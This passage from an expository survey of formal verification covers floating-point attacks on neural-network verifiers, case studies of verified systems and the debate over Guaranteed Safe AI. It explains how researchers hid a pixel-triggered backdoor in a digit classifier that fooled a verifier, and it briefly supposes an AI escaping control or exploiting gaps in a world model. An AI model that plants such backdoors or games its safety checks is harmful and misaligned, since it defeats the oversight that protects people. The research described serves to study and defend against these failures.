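With real numbers, both results would be 1. Rounding can also cause errors at ordinary values. In real arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994.

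### False claims of robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether an attacker who controls only the input images could exploit such errors. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to give an exact answer to every robustness question. They lowered each image's brightness until MIPVerify could barely confirm that the network was robust. They then took the nearby image that came closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it until rounding error changed the network's answer.

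They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. MIPVerify's claim was false in 82 of the 320 cases. It was false in 32 of the 64 cases that used one fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the 256 that used the other four methods. The researchers had deliberately moved the images to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so these are not error rates for ordinary photographs.

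CROWN, a verifier that uses conservative approximations, did not accept any of the darkened MNIST images, because those approximations gave it a margin that MIPVerify lacked. But when Jia and Rinard also designed the network, they produced one that CROWN certified even though it failed under all five methods.

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a switch built from the sum shown above. One neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it and then adds 1. The running network does this in order and gets 1. The optimisation software inside MIPVerify adds the terms in a different order and gets 0, so the verifier treats the switch as permanently off. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three optimisation programs, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

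They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary accuracy tests never trigger the backdoor. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original network, but the true figure was 100%.

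A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, so Zombori and colleagues disguised it as a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, these weights average about 6.5. MIPVerify missed between 92% and 99% of the disguised switches at 2⁵⁴ with all three optimisation programs, and missed all of them at larger values. The researchers also found an easy defence: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The huge numbers then no longer cancel exactly, which disables the backdoor about half the time. In a test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the images. However, the defence targets this trick, and the researchers expected others to exist.

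A perfectly accurate verifier would not solve the problem either, because the rounding error can occur in the running network instead. An attacker can add a neuron that computes 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ and swaps the network's answers if the result is 0. The result is 0 on a machine that adds from left to right, but 1 on a machine that subtracts first. A verifier that calculates with real numbers always gets 1, so it approves the network even if the customer's machine would give wrong answers.

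### A verified verifier

In the experiments with MIPVerify and CROWN, nobody had formally verified the verifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested one that had been through formal verification. Toby Murray, who also worked on seL4's proof about secrets, chose a program that computes with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. It certifies an image if

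m > L · ε,

where m is the lead of the winning class over a rival and L is a limit on how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is 5 and L is 10, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. L is usually an overestimate, so Murray wanted to know whether this caution was enough to absorb the network's rounding errors.

Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tested, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in ordinary use. He also searched the certified test images at the distances people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found no false certificates.

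He then altered the networks as an attacker might, adding a large constant to every neuron in one layer and cancelling it in the next. With real numbers this makes almost no difference. But a 32-bit floating-point number near one million can only be a multiple of 1/16, so rounding removes the fine detail of each neuron's original value. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the verifier certified images much as before.

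| Altered network | Constant added | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The search could miss some false certificates, so the real numbers may be higher. The verifier could not distinguish the original networks from the altered ones because it did not check the size of the rounding errors.

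Murray's replacement accounts for rounding errors. In simplified form, it requires m > L · ε + D, where D is an upper limit on those errors for every image within the distance ε. It rejected all the certificates that he had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per image. It certified somewhat fewer images, mainly for CIFAR-10, but measurements made before deployment recovered most of that loss. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The theory also assumes a particular rounding rule and covers only certain kinds of network, which are much simpler than a modern language model.

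### Enlarge the model, constrain the hardware or narrow the claim

Engineers have three ways to respond when a proof's model leaves out something that the machine does.

| Response | seL4 | Constant-time code | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the model | Add caches and time to the proofs | Add power use and prefetching to the list of leaks | Include rounding errors |
| Constrain the hardware | Require instructions such as `fence.t` | Turn off the prefetcher while handling secrets | Use coarse numbers that leave no room for rounding differences |
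| Narrow the claim | Promise nothing about timing | Name the processors on which the proof applies | Name the software and hardware on which the proof applies |

Enlarging the model works best for rounding, because a public standard defines the result of each floating-point operation. But the standard does not fix the order in which a machine adds a long list of numbers. Zombori and colleagues warn that a parallel computer may have exponentially many possible orders, all of which a verifier would have to cover. Current tools also cannot model everything exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural-network code, with the arithmetic as a computer would perform it. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

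Processors are harder to model than arithmetic because manufacturers keep much of the design secret and change it with each generation. Requiring the hardware to behave in specified ways avoids this problem, since a kernel developer can rely on an instruction that empties a cache without knowing how the cache works. The main drawback is that people will go on using chips without the new features for years. For example, programs can switch off the prefetcher that GoFetch exploits on Apple's M3 chips, but not on the older M1 and M2. Somebody also has to check that each new chip behaves as specified.

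For neural networks, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding all values so coarsely that small differences between machines disappear. They also warn against verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. That margin would cover typical rounding errors, but an attacker who designs the network can make the errors larger than any margin chosen in advance.

The easiest response is to narrow the claim. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. *TAO* (2025) describes a system for checking that somebody has run a neural network correctly. Its claim includes a tolerance, so the system accepts any result within set error limits for each operation instead of requiring identical digits.

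The value of a narrower claim depends on what it still guarantees. Without a guarantee about timing, seL4 still prevents programs from overwriting each other's memory, which is useful on any computer. A guarantee that a network is robust in exact arithmetic does not strictly apply to the computers people use, because they round their results. Murray's results suggest that it still has some practical value for a company that trained the network itself, because the rounding errors are then likely to be tiny. The company should not rely on such a guarantee for a network from a supplier it does not trust.

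## Service records and surveys of verified systems

The accidents, attacks and audits described so far show how verified and certified systems fail, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many systems are in use and how long each has run, including those that never failed. Nobody records this for verified software. The closest substitutes are the well-documented histories of a few systems and some surveys of projects that used proofs or model checking.

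### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave control of its Deep Space 1 spacecraft to Remote Agent, an artificial-intelligence program that planned the spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. Less than 24 hours later, the Executive, the part that carried out the plans, stopped responding. Two tasks had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had model-checked the Executive's core services. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they turned about 3,000 lines of program into a 500-line model in about 12 person-weeks. The model checker Spin then searched every order in which a few tasks could run and found five errors, four of which arose because tasks interrupted each other at unexpected moments. The programmers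 thought testing would probably have missed them.

One of these errors worked as follows:

1. A background task checks whether anything has changed and finds that nothing has.
2. It decides to sleep until it receives a signal.
3. Before it falls asleep, something changes and the signal arrives.
4. The task isn't listening yet, so it misses the signal and goes to sleep anyway.

The researchers recommended combining the check and the wait into one step that nothing could interrupt. The deadlock in space came from the same mistake in another part of the Executive. Programmers had written that part after the 1997 study ended, and nobody model-checked it before the flight. More than 300 hours of system testing had not exposed the mistake either, because the deadlock needed very unlikely timing.

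This was a gap in coverage, not a wrong environment model, because the mistake in the program's own logic could cause a deadlock even if every assumption about the spacecraft was true.

After the flight, the Ames researchers spent a weekend testing whether model checking could have caught the error. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled those lines, without being told where the error might be, and found the deadlock. But members of both groups had noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they would have found an unfamiliar one.

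The team had expected the earlier work to protect more of the program than it did. *Formal Verification*, a mailing-list post by Garret (2016), recalls that the software was too large to verify completely, so the developers built it around a verified core. In theory, anything built on that core would also be free of deadlocks. Garret used to believe this but now thinks the flight disproved it. The model checking had covered only the core's behaviour, and a programmer could still write a faulty wait in code that used the core.

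*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reasonably counts Remote Agent as a success for formal methods. Model checking had found the same kind of error before the deadlock occurred in space. The deadlock did little damage, since engineers on the ground found the cause the same afternoon and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday.

### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam and about two million people from North Sea storm surges. Its two floating gates, each 210 m long, normally rest in docks on either side of a shipping channel. When forecasts predict dangerously high water, a computer system called BOS starts closing the barrier. The docks fill with water, and the gates float into the channel, take on water and sink to the bottom.

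The designers gave the job of closing and opening the barrier to a computer system, BOS, because they estimated that people fail at such complex tasks about once in 1,000 attempts. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) reports that BOS was required to fail less than once in 10,000 times when closing the barrier and less than once in 100,000 when opening it. The limit for opening was stricter because river water building up behind closed gates could destroy them.

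Most of the formal work on BOS went into specifying it, although it is sometimes described as a formally verified system. The engineers wrote 20,000 lines of specification, mainly in Z, a notation based on set theory. They also used Promela, Spin's input language, to model how the processes communicate, and checked these models for deadlocks. They did not completely prove any of the 450,000 lines of program code. They found more errors while writing the formal descriptions than by analysing them afterwards.

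Chaudron and colleagues reported that most problems occurred in modules that had no formal specification or had one written in a hurry. This finding is encouraging, but it comes from interviews with project members rather than measurements, and two of the three researchers worked for the company that built BOS.

The most important rules, which determine when and how to operate the barrier, were not formalised at all. They are in a module called the BOS script. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues later translated part of it from ordinary text into a formal model, as described in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*. They first wrote a rule that the water level in the docks may rise only after the harbour control centre has confirmed a message. The barrier's experts told them that if no confirmation arrives in time, BOS should issue a warning and carry on. A controller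 proved correct against the first version could have left Rotterdam exposed to a storm surge if the control centre did not reply.

Goorden and colleagues also found that few people in industry can still read the original Z and Promela specifications. This makes old assumptions harder to check, even those the designers wrote down.

### What a clean record can show

BOS closed the barrier on its own for the first time on 11 November 2007, and Goorden and colleagues wrote that it was still working as intended about 15 years later. But the barrier closes only once a year for a test, and rarely for a storm. The last storm closure before they wrote was in January 2018.

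If closures are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure probability of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would take 299 closures of the barrier without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At one test a year, that would take about three centuries. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 closures.

The official reliability figure therefore has to be calculated, and in 2006 it became a public issue. The responsible minister wrote to parliament in February, two computer scientists questioned the barrier's reliability in a trade paper in April, and outside experts delivered a second opinion in June. Dutch law now allows the barrier at most one failure to close per 100 requests. This limit covers the whole barrier, including its pumps, motors and operators, whereas the limit of 1 in 10,000 applied only to BOS.

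### A model of the second control system

BOS sends its orders to other computers, including BesW, which controls the pumps, valves and dock doors. The software is due for replacement, and Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public-works agency, wants formal descriptions of the new version. Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025), in *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, therefore modelled BesW, including its test modes and responses to broken equipment. The model has about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible states. They published its main simplifications:

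| In the model | At the barrier |
|---|---|
| Water levels take a few representative values | Water levels vary continuously |
| Only some combinations of pump and valve failures occur | Other combinations are possible |
| Each measurement arrives as one finished value | Software often calculates it from many sensors |
| A single action operates a device | Some devices need a signal that lasts for a set time |
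| BOS sends commands only in a logical order | The design document would let BesW accept others, such as moving a gate out while the dock door is shut |

The last row is an assumption in one program about another. It is reasonable if BOS works, but a fault in BOS could make it false.

Beers and colleagues checked 40 properties, and 36 held immediately. For example, BesW finishes opening a dock door only when at least two limit switches indicate that the door is open, so one faulty switch cannot make it stop too early. The team reworded three others until they held, including one that experts had deliberately made false to test whether the tools would detect it. The last described a function that the designers had since abandoned.

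Building the model also exposed a fault in the design document. When pumps break down, the software can run more pumps than the electricity supply allows. A tester could easily miss this, because it appears only after pumps have failed.

The proofs concern a specification, so they do not cover the programs that run the barrier today. Beers and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, researchers compared the C++ code for a BOS component that predicts excessive water levels with its Z specification and found discrepancies. Outsiders also cannot compare the BesW model with the barrier, because Rijkswaterstaat keeps the model confidential for security reasons.

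### Software, hardware or people?

Engineers estimate the barrier's reliability with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure to close back to every combination of broken parts that could cause it. Waasdorp's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (2025), looks for events that this tree leaves out. The contributions of these events given below are estimates and do not describe causes of recorded failures.

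| Source of risk | What Waasdorp found |
|---|---|
| Software | The programs that steer the dock doors contribute most, but their reliability figures come from an outdated method. Moving them up one reliability class lowers the calculated risk by a fifth. |
| Hardware | After that change, one type of motherboard appears in all the leading failure paths. |
| People | Operators can step in when equipment fails, but nobody has checked their assumed success rate against real performance. |

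Operators greatly affect the barrier's estimated failure probability. The fault tree alone gives about 7%. Waasdorp uses 1% when operators' interventions are included, which implies that operators would rescue about six out of every seven failed closures. The designers automated the barrier because they didn't trust people to close it reliably, but it now seems to depend on people to meet its legal limit. Waasdorp's estimate ranges from 0.4% if operators are well trained to 9% if they are untrained.

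People can also cause hardware failures. In one case, nobody tested a water pump after maintenance, and the fault appeared only when operators needed the pump.

Waasdorp listed 58 events or conditions that the analysis might omit, including hail, a pandemic, a ship blocking the gates and the loss of knowledge between generations of staff. He compiled the list alone and discarded most entries as too unlikely or already covered. Two of the remaining concerns are assumptions in the fault tree, which mostly treats parts as failing at a constant rate, although old parts wear out, and treats the barrier as equally reliable in every storm. The second assumption is worrying because the barrier has never had to close in a storm as severe as the one it was designed for.

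Four experts then estimated how much various omitted events would raise the risk. Their middle estimates averaged 5%. One expert thought storm conditions could raise it by as much as 100%, while another gave negative figures for some human decisions, reasoning that people could make closure more reliable.

The effect on the total depends heavily on the arithmetic. If the missing events together increase a 1% risk by a twentieth, the result is 1.05%. A second calculation in the thesis gives about 32%. That figure can be reproduced by treating the list as 36 independent events, each with a 1.05% chance of stopping the barrier:

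1 − (1 − 0.0105)³⁶ ≈ 0.32.

But even if the missing events added no risk, the same formula would give 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. Almost all of the result comes from counting the original 1% repeatedly. Waasdorp warns that these totals are only illustrative. They are not evidence that the barrier would fail in one storm out of three.

### Trains and drones

Verified software probably has its best service record in driverless trains. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with safety software developed with the B method. In this method, engineers start with an abstract specification, add detail in stages until they have a program, and prove at each stage that the new version still satisfies the previous one. The developers reported finding no errors in the proved software after finishing the proofs, either in testing or in the first years of service.

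A smaller project shows what such proofs assume. The control software for the automatic shuttle at Roissy airport, outside Paris, was also developed with the B method. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) quotes one of its safety properties, which requires the software to treat a section of track as occupied if something interrupts a light beam at the section's edge or if the section's detector registers a train.

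This property specifies how the software responds to its sensors. It keeps trains apart only if every train triggers at least one sensor, an assumption that is part of the environment model. The shuttle's developers proved that the code follows the formal model, but they compared the model with the written requirements by hand. They also skipped unit testing, which tests individual pieces of code, because they expected the proofs to make it unnecessary.

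Railways suit this approach unusually well. The operator owns the track, keeps other traffic off it and decides which trains may use it, so engineers can make many of their assumptions true. A train can also stop when the software cannot determine whether it is safe to continue, while an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state.

The HACMS programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested verified software against attackers. From 2012, its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used the seL4 kernel, whose proofs do not cover timing channels, to isolate the flight controls from less trusted programs. The "red team" that DARPA hired to break in had easily taken over the original quadcopter. On the rebuilt helicopter, the attackers started with control of the camera software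 and had six weeks, but could not reach the flight controls.

This test is better evidence than a service record without failures, because skilled people were trying to cause a failure. But it was short compared with the 12 years between the Wi-Fi handshake proof and the KRACK attack, and the teams had not proved all of the helicopter's software. An enemy also might not need to break into the flight controls if it could jam the radio or send the aircraft false position signals.

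### What the surveys counted

Huang and colleagues began with 65 candidate systems and selected 32 that were formally verified and deployed. Their list includes compilers, cryptographic libraries, operating systems, aircraft software and a nuclear reactor's protection system. It shows that verification is practical in many industries.

The survey does not provide a failure rate, partly because it defines "deployed" broadly. A system qualified if several users ran it in production or if anyone could download it from the Web. A research compiler with a few users therefore counts the same as a program that has protected a reactor for decades. For commercial systems, the researchers often had to rely on documents from the builders or interviews with them.

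Two of the systems show how much the benefits of verification can differ:

- At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, analysts compared the main protection system's code with its specification. They raised about 2,000 comments. Around 40% of these led to minor changes or further checks, but none revealed a major problem.
- In the Netherlands, researchers analysed the emergency software of a road tunnel that was already in use. Modelling and analysing it took a PhD student about two weeks. They found a deadlock that unit tests and code reviews had missed.

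The Sizewell B analysis took about 250 person-years and mostly confirmed that the software was good. The tunnel study took much less effort and found a serious bug. The effort spent on verification therefore does not reliably predict how many faults it will find, since careful developers may have left few.

In an older survey, *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues collected data on 54 industrial projects, of which 26% were in transport and 22% in finance. They used developer questionnaires for 48 of the projects and published accounts for the other six. Formal methods had improved quality in 92% of the projects. The researchers called this a "highly biased sample", because they had approached projects already known to use formal methods and relied on participants to judge their own work.

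In the survey, 14% of the projects from the 1990s used model checking, compared with 59% of those from the following decade. The use of proof fell from 33% to 22%, though the sample was too small to establish a real decline. "Formal methods" in these results therefore often means a search through a simplified model, so the 92% figure cannot be used to judge proofs about code.

### Selection and careful engineering

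Catalogues of failures and surveys of successes distort the record in opposite directions. People publish failures, but they have little to write about when a program works for 20 years without trouble.

Published cases can greatly overstate how often verified systems fail if failures are written up more often than successes. Suppose 1,000 verified systems are in service and ten of them fail. If half the failures are written up but only 1% of the successes, readers will find five failures and about ten successes. Failures will then make up about a third of the published cases, even though only 1% of the systems failed.

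Surveys of developers can miss unsuccessful projects. A team that abandoned its proofs halfway has no verified system to report, and a team with a disappointing result may not answer the questionnaire. Confidential systems may be missing from both surveys and service records.

Verified systems also tend to get unusually careful engineering. The BOS team followed strict coding rules, reviewed its designs and used independent testers. Sizewell B has a second protection system that uses magnetic logic instead of microprocessors, so a software error in the first should not disable both. If such a system runs for decades without an accident, the proofs may be only part of the reason. Chaudron and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of formal methods from that of the other techniques.

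Some systems have done well with much less formal work. Chien describes the Autonomous Sciencecraft, software that chose and scheduled observations for a NASA satellite, Earth Observing One. NASA planned a six-month trial but used the software from 2004 to 2017. It had more than 100,000 lines of code, and its main formal checks were programs that scan code for common mistakes. The engineers relied on extensive testing, studied more than 80 ways the software could harm the satellite, and designed several layers of the system to block dangerous commands. Chien also cites 0.1 remaining defects per 1,000 lines of code for the space shuttle's flight software, compared with 1.4 in a broad survey of software.

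The ideal experiment would have two equally good teams build the same system, one with proofs and one without, but few organisations would pay to build a system twice. A cheaper alternative is to compare the proved and unproved parts of one system. In the three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues audited, the connecting code had 11 bugs and the proved protocols had none. The same developers wrote both, so a general difference in skill can't explain the result. They may still have taken less care over the connecting code because they found it less interesting.

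### How much harm could proofs prevent?

In 1994 MacKenzie counted deaths instead of systems. He looked for accidental deaths anywhere in the world, up to the end of 1992, in which a computer had played a part. His total was about 1,100, plus or minus 1,000. The margin is wide because many accidents go unreported and the computer's role is often disputed.

MacKenzie attributed more than 90% of the deaths to the way people and computers worked together, about 4% to physical faults and about 3% to software errors. If these shares were typical, perfect proofs about code would have prevented few of the deaths. The count is old, and a few large disasters dominate it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, equal to almost a third of his total, and would probably also belong in the largest category.

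The count of deaths also leaves out people whom reliable software saved. And if engineers put their best efforts into critical software because they feared its errors, that work would partly explain a low number of deaths from software errors.

The percentages make the categories look more distinct than they are. Nearly all the deaths that MacKenzie attributed to software errors happened in February 1991, when an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly in binary. The rounding error accumulated, and after the battery had run continuously for about 100 hours it had reached a third of a second, enough to make the radar search for the missile in the wrong place. This was a software error, but it was harmless for the first several hours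 after each restart, and the Army had assumed that crews would not leave a battery running for days.

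## Proposals to guarantee AI safety with a world model

The Patriot's designers had to predict how soldiers would use one weapon. An AI system that gives medical advice or runs a power grid affects much more of the world, and a proof that it is safe needs a description of whatever it might affect. *Guaranteed Safe AI* is a family of proposals for writing such descriptions and proving AI systems safe against them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined the family. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their framework has three parts:

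- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a numerical limit on the risk, that holds for the AI within the world model.

In the level crossing example, the world model corresponds to W, and the safety specification is closer to the requirement R than to S. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs. For example, it could show that a chatbot never recommends more than a certain dose, but not that the advice won't injure a patient, because that also depends on how well the patient's kidneys work.

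Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this approach to testing because test results depend on assumptions that may stop being true. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the old figure would then no longer apply. A world model has the same problem, since somebody has to predict how drivers will respond.

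### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Their scale for world models has six levels, and each allows a different kind of mistake.

| Level | World model | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the program | Anything, and nobody has a list to check |
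| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Anything unlike the training data |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people made | Whatever the human-made models also leave out |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Whatever the experts do not think of |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | The starting conditions, which people have to measure |
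| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing outside the machine, but few useful specifications qualify |

The scale for specifications runs from no specification, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete statement of everything humans might want in any context. The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee, through several kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least Level 8 out of 10 on the verifier scale, where people know how much the verifier has left unchecked.

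Engineers could combine levels by using a strict model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That rating is generous, because engineers also wrote the assumptions behind the A320's landing logic by hand, and those would belong at Level 3 at best.

### If the world model is wrong

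Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately.

Their first answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The AI then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the AI acts once a second and ε is one in a million, this comes to about 92% for a day, 55% for a week, and almost nothing for a year. Keeping it at 99% for a year would take an ε of about 3 in 10 billion.

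The formula is correct, but people have to supply ε, which can't be derived from the proof. The formula is also better suited to random mistakes, and many of the mistakes in accident reports were not random. For example, an ε estimated from Ariane 4's flights would have been close to zero and useless for Ariane 5.

The second answer is that an AI that escaped human control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to plan in, and people should therefore be able to model it too. But an attack can require much less modelling than a defence. Vanhoef needed to understand only one handshake to break Wi-Fi, while a model that ruled out his attack would have had to include every way of installing a key. An AI could likewise succeed with a good model of one weakness.

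Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The Ariane 5 inquiry supports making such beliefs explicit, but people can write down only the assumptions they notice.

### The appeal to physical law

Two of the 17 authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro runs a research organisation called Beneficial AI Research. They wrote that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and argued that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They want chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and similar controls on drones, laboratories and factories.

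Dalrymple and colleagues compare the guarantees from hardware that blocks unproved programs to "immutable laws of physics". The comparison is fair for a program running on a chip that works as designed. But unlike a law of physics, the guarantee holds only if the chip was built correctly and nobody has tampered with it. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

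Tegmark and Omohundro also call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and they cite flaws in SSH as a reason to do so. But SSH already had several security proofs when the Terrapin attack on it appeared, the same year as their paper. The specification is easy to write, but it would permit some break-ins, because an attacker who had extracted a key by timing the processor would log in with valid credentials.

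An older objection is that our understanding of physics might change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Omohundro's answer relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll puts the limit at about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. This is a good answer to Goertzel, and none of the accidents described earlier resulted from a mistake in the laws of physics.

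One of Andrew Dickson's main points in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed criticism of both papers, was that people can know the laws of physics and still be far from able to predict their effects. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argued, people would need to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. People would also need initial measurements for the simulation. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

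Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. His example was an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, which obeys

m · d²x/dt² = −kx,

where m is the mass, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the speed. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. This limit holds forever, and nobody has to simulate a single swing.

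The example also shows which false assumptions matter. The equation leaves out friction, but friction only reduces the energy, so the limit still holds. A passer-by who pushes the weight adds energy, so the limit may no longer hold. Engineers often find simple limits like this for machines they have designed, but nobody has found one for the human immune system.

### The DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that machines that make DNA "would not operate without a proof of safety", so that terrorists could not use them to make a virus. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, criticised this idea in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

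Omohundro responded that he had something much simpler in mind. A government database or a research committee would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would refuse anything unsigned. If somebody opened the machine, a sensor would erase its keys. The argument for safety would then look like this:

- W: the authority signs only harmless sequences; attackers can't steal its signing key or use another machine; the sensor always detects tampering in time.
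- S: the machine makes a sequence only if it has a valid signature.
- R: nobody makes a dangerous virus.

Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine's software meets S without using any biology. The first assumption does depend on biology, because a committee has to judge each sequence. The second assumption is false at present. Omohundro himself complained that anyone can buy an uncontrolled machine for a few thousand dollars.

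One reader's accusation that Dickson attacked a position nobody held is only partly fair. Dalrymple and colleagues did propose machines that cannot make "certain pathogens", which is close to Omohundro's version. But Tegmark and Omohundro had also written that AI would produce biochemical designs only if they were "provably safe for humans", and Dickson responded to that claim as written.

Dickson's last objection applies even to the simpler machine. A buyer can check a proof on any computer, but the proof doesn't show whether the machine delivered is the one it describes or one with a hidden back door. Dickson expected that people would need continual physical inspections. A tamper sensor helps after the machine leaves the factory, but not if the factory built it wrongly. The VIPER project had a mild form of this problem when manufacturers apparently worked from different documents than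 the people doing the proof.

### Guarantees and estimates

Dickson read the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero and observed that no physical machine in use comes with a proof that it will never fail, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. The closest examples cover only software. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the programs that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

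A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven limit on the probability of harm, even if that limit were above zero. Dickson doubted that this would help with a DNA machine, since a single failure could be disastrous and determined people would try to cause one. He also thought that a model good enough for 50% confidence would need nearly as much detail as one good enough for certainty.

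A safety guarantee could still be useful if the probability of failure it allowed were small enough. Aviation regulators accept a catastrophic failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. But that rate applies to failures that nobody is trying to cause, and an AI that searches for gaps in a world model could deliberately cause an otherwise unlikely event.

Omohundro's favourite counterexample was the world's bridges. There are about five million, and they rarely fall down because engineers follow well-tested design rules. He proposed translating those rules into Lean so that an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows them. Another commenter answered that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and look for a weakness the rules don't cover.

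Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices probably would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wanted proofs that cover every attack open to "a specified class of adversaries". Such proofs require someone to specify both the class and everything an attack might exploit. Protocol proofs that used Dolev and Yao's attacker model sometimes failed because they left out something an attack could exploit.

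A third commenter pointed out, more clearly than either side had, that proving a program will never harm anything else is much harder than proving it resists attack. Proving that it resists attack is hard but familiar work, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. A proof that it will never cause harm would need a description of every other system the program might contact, to rule out cases such as a series of ordinary requests triggering an unknown bug in someone's database.

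### ARIA's change of plan

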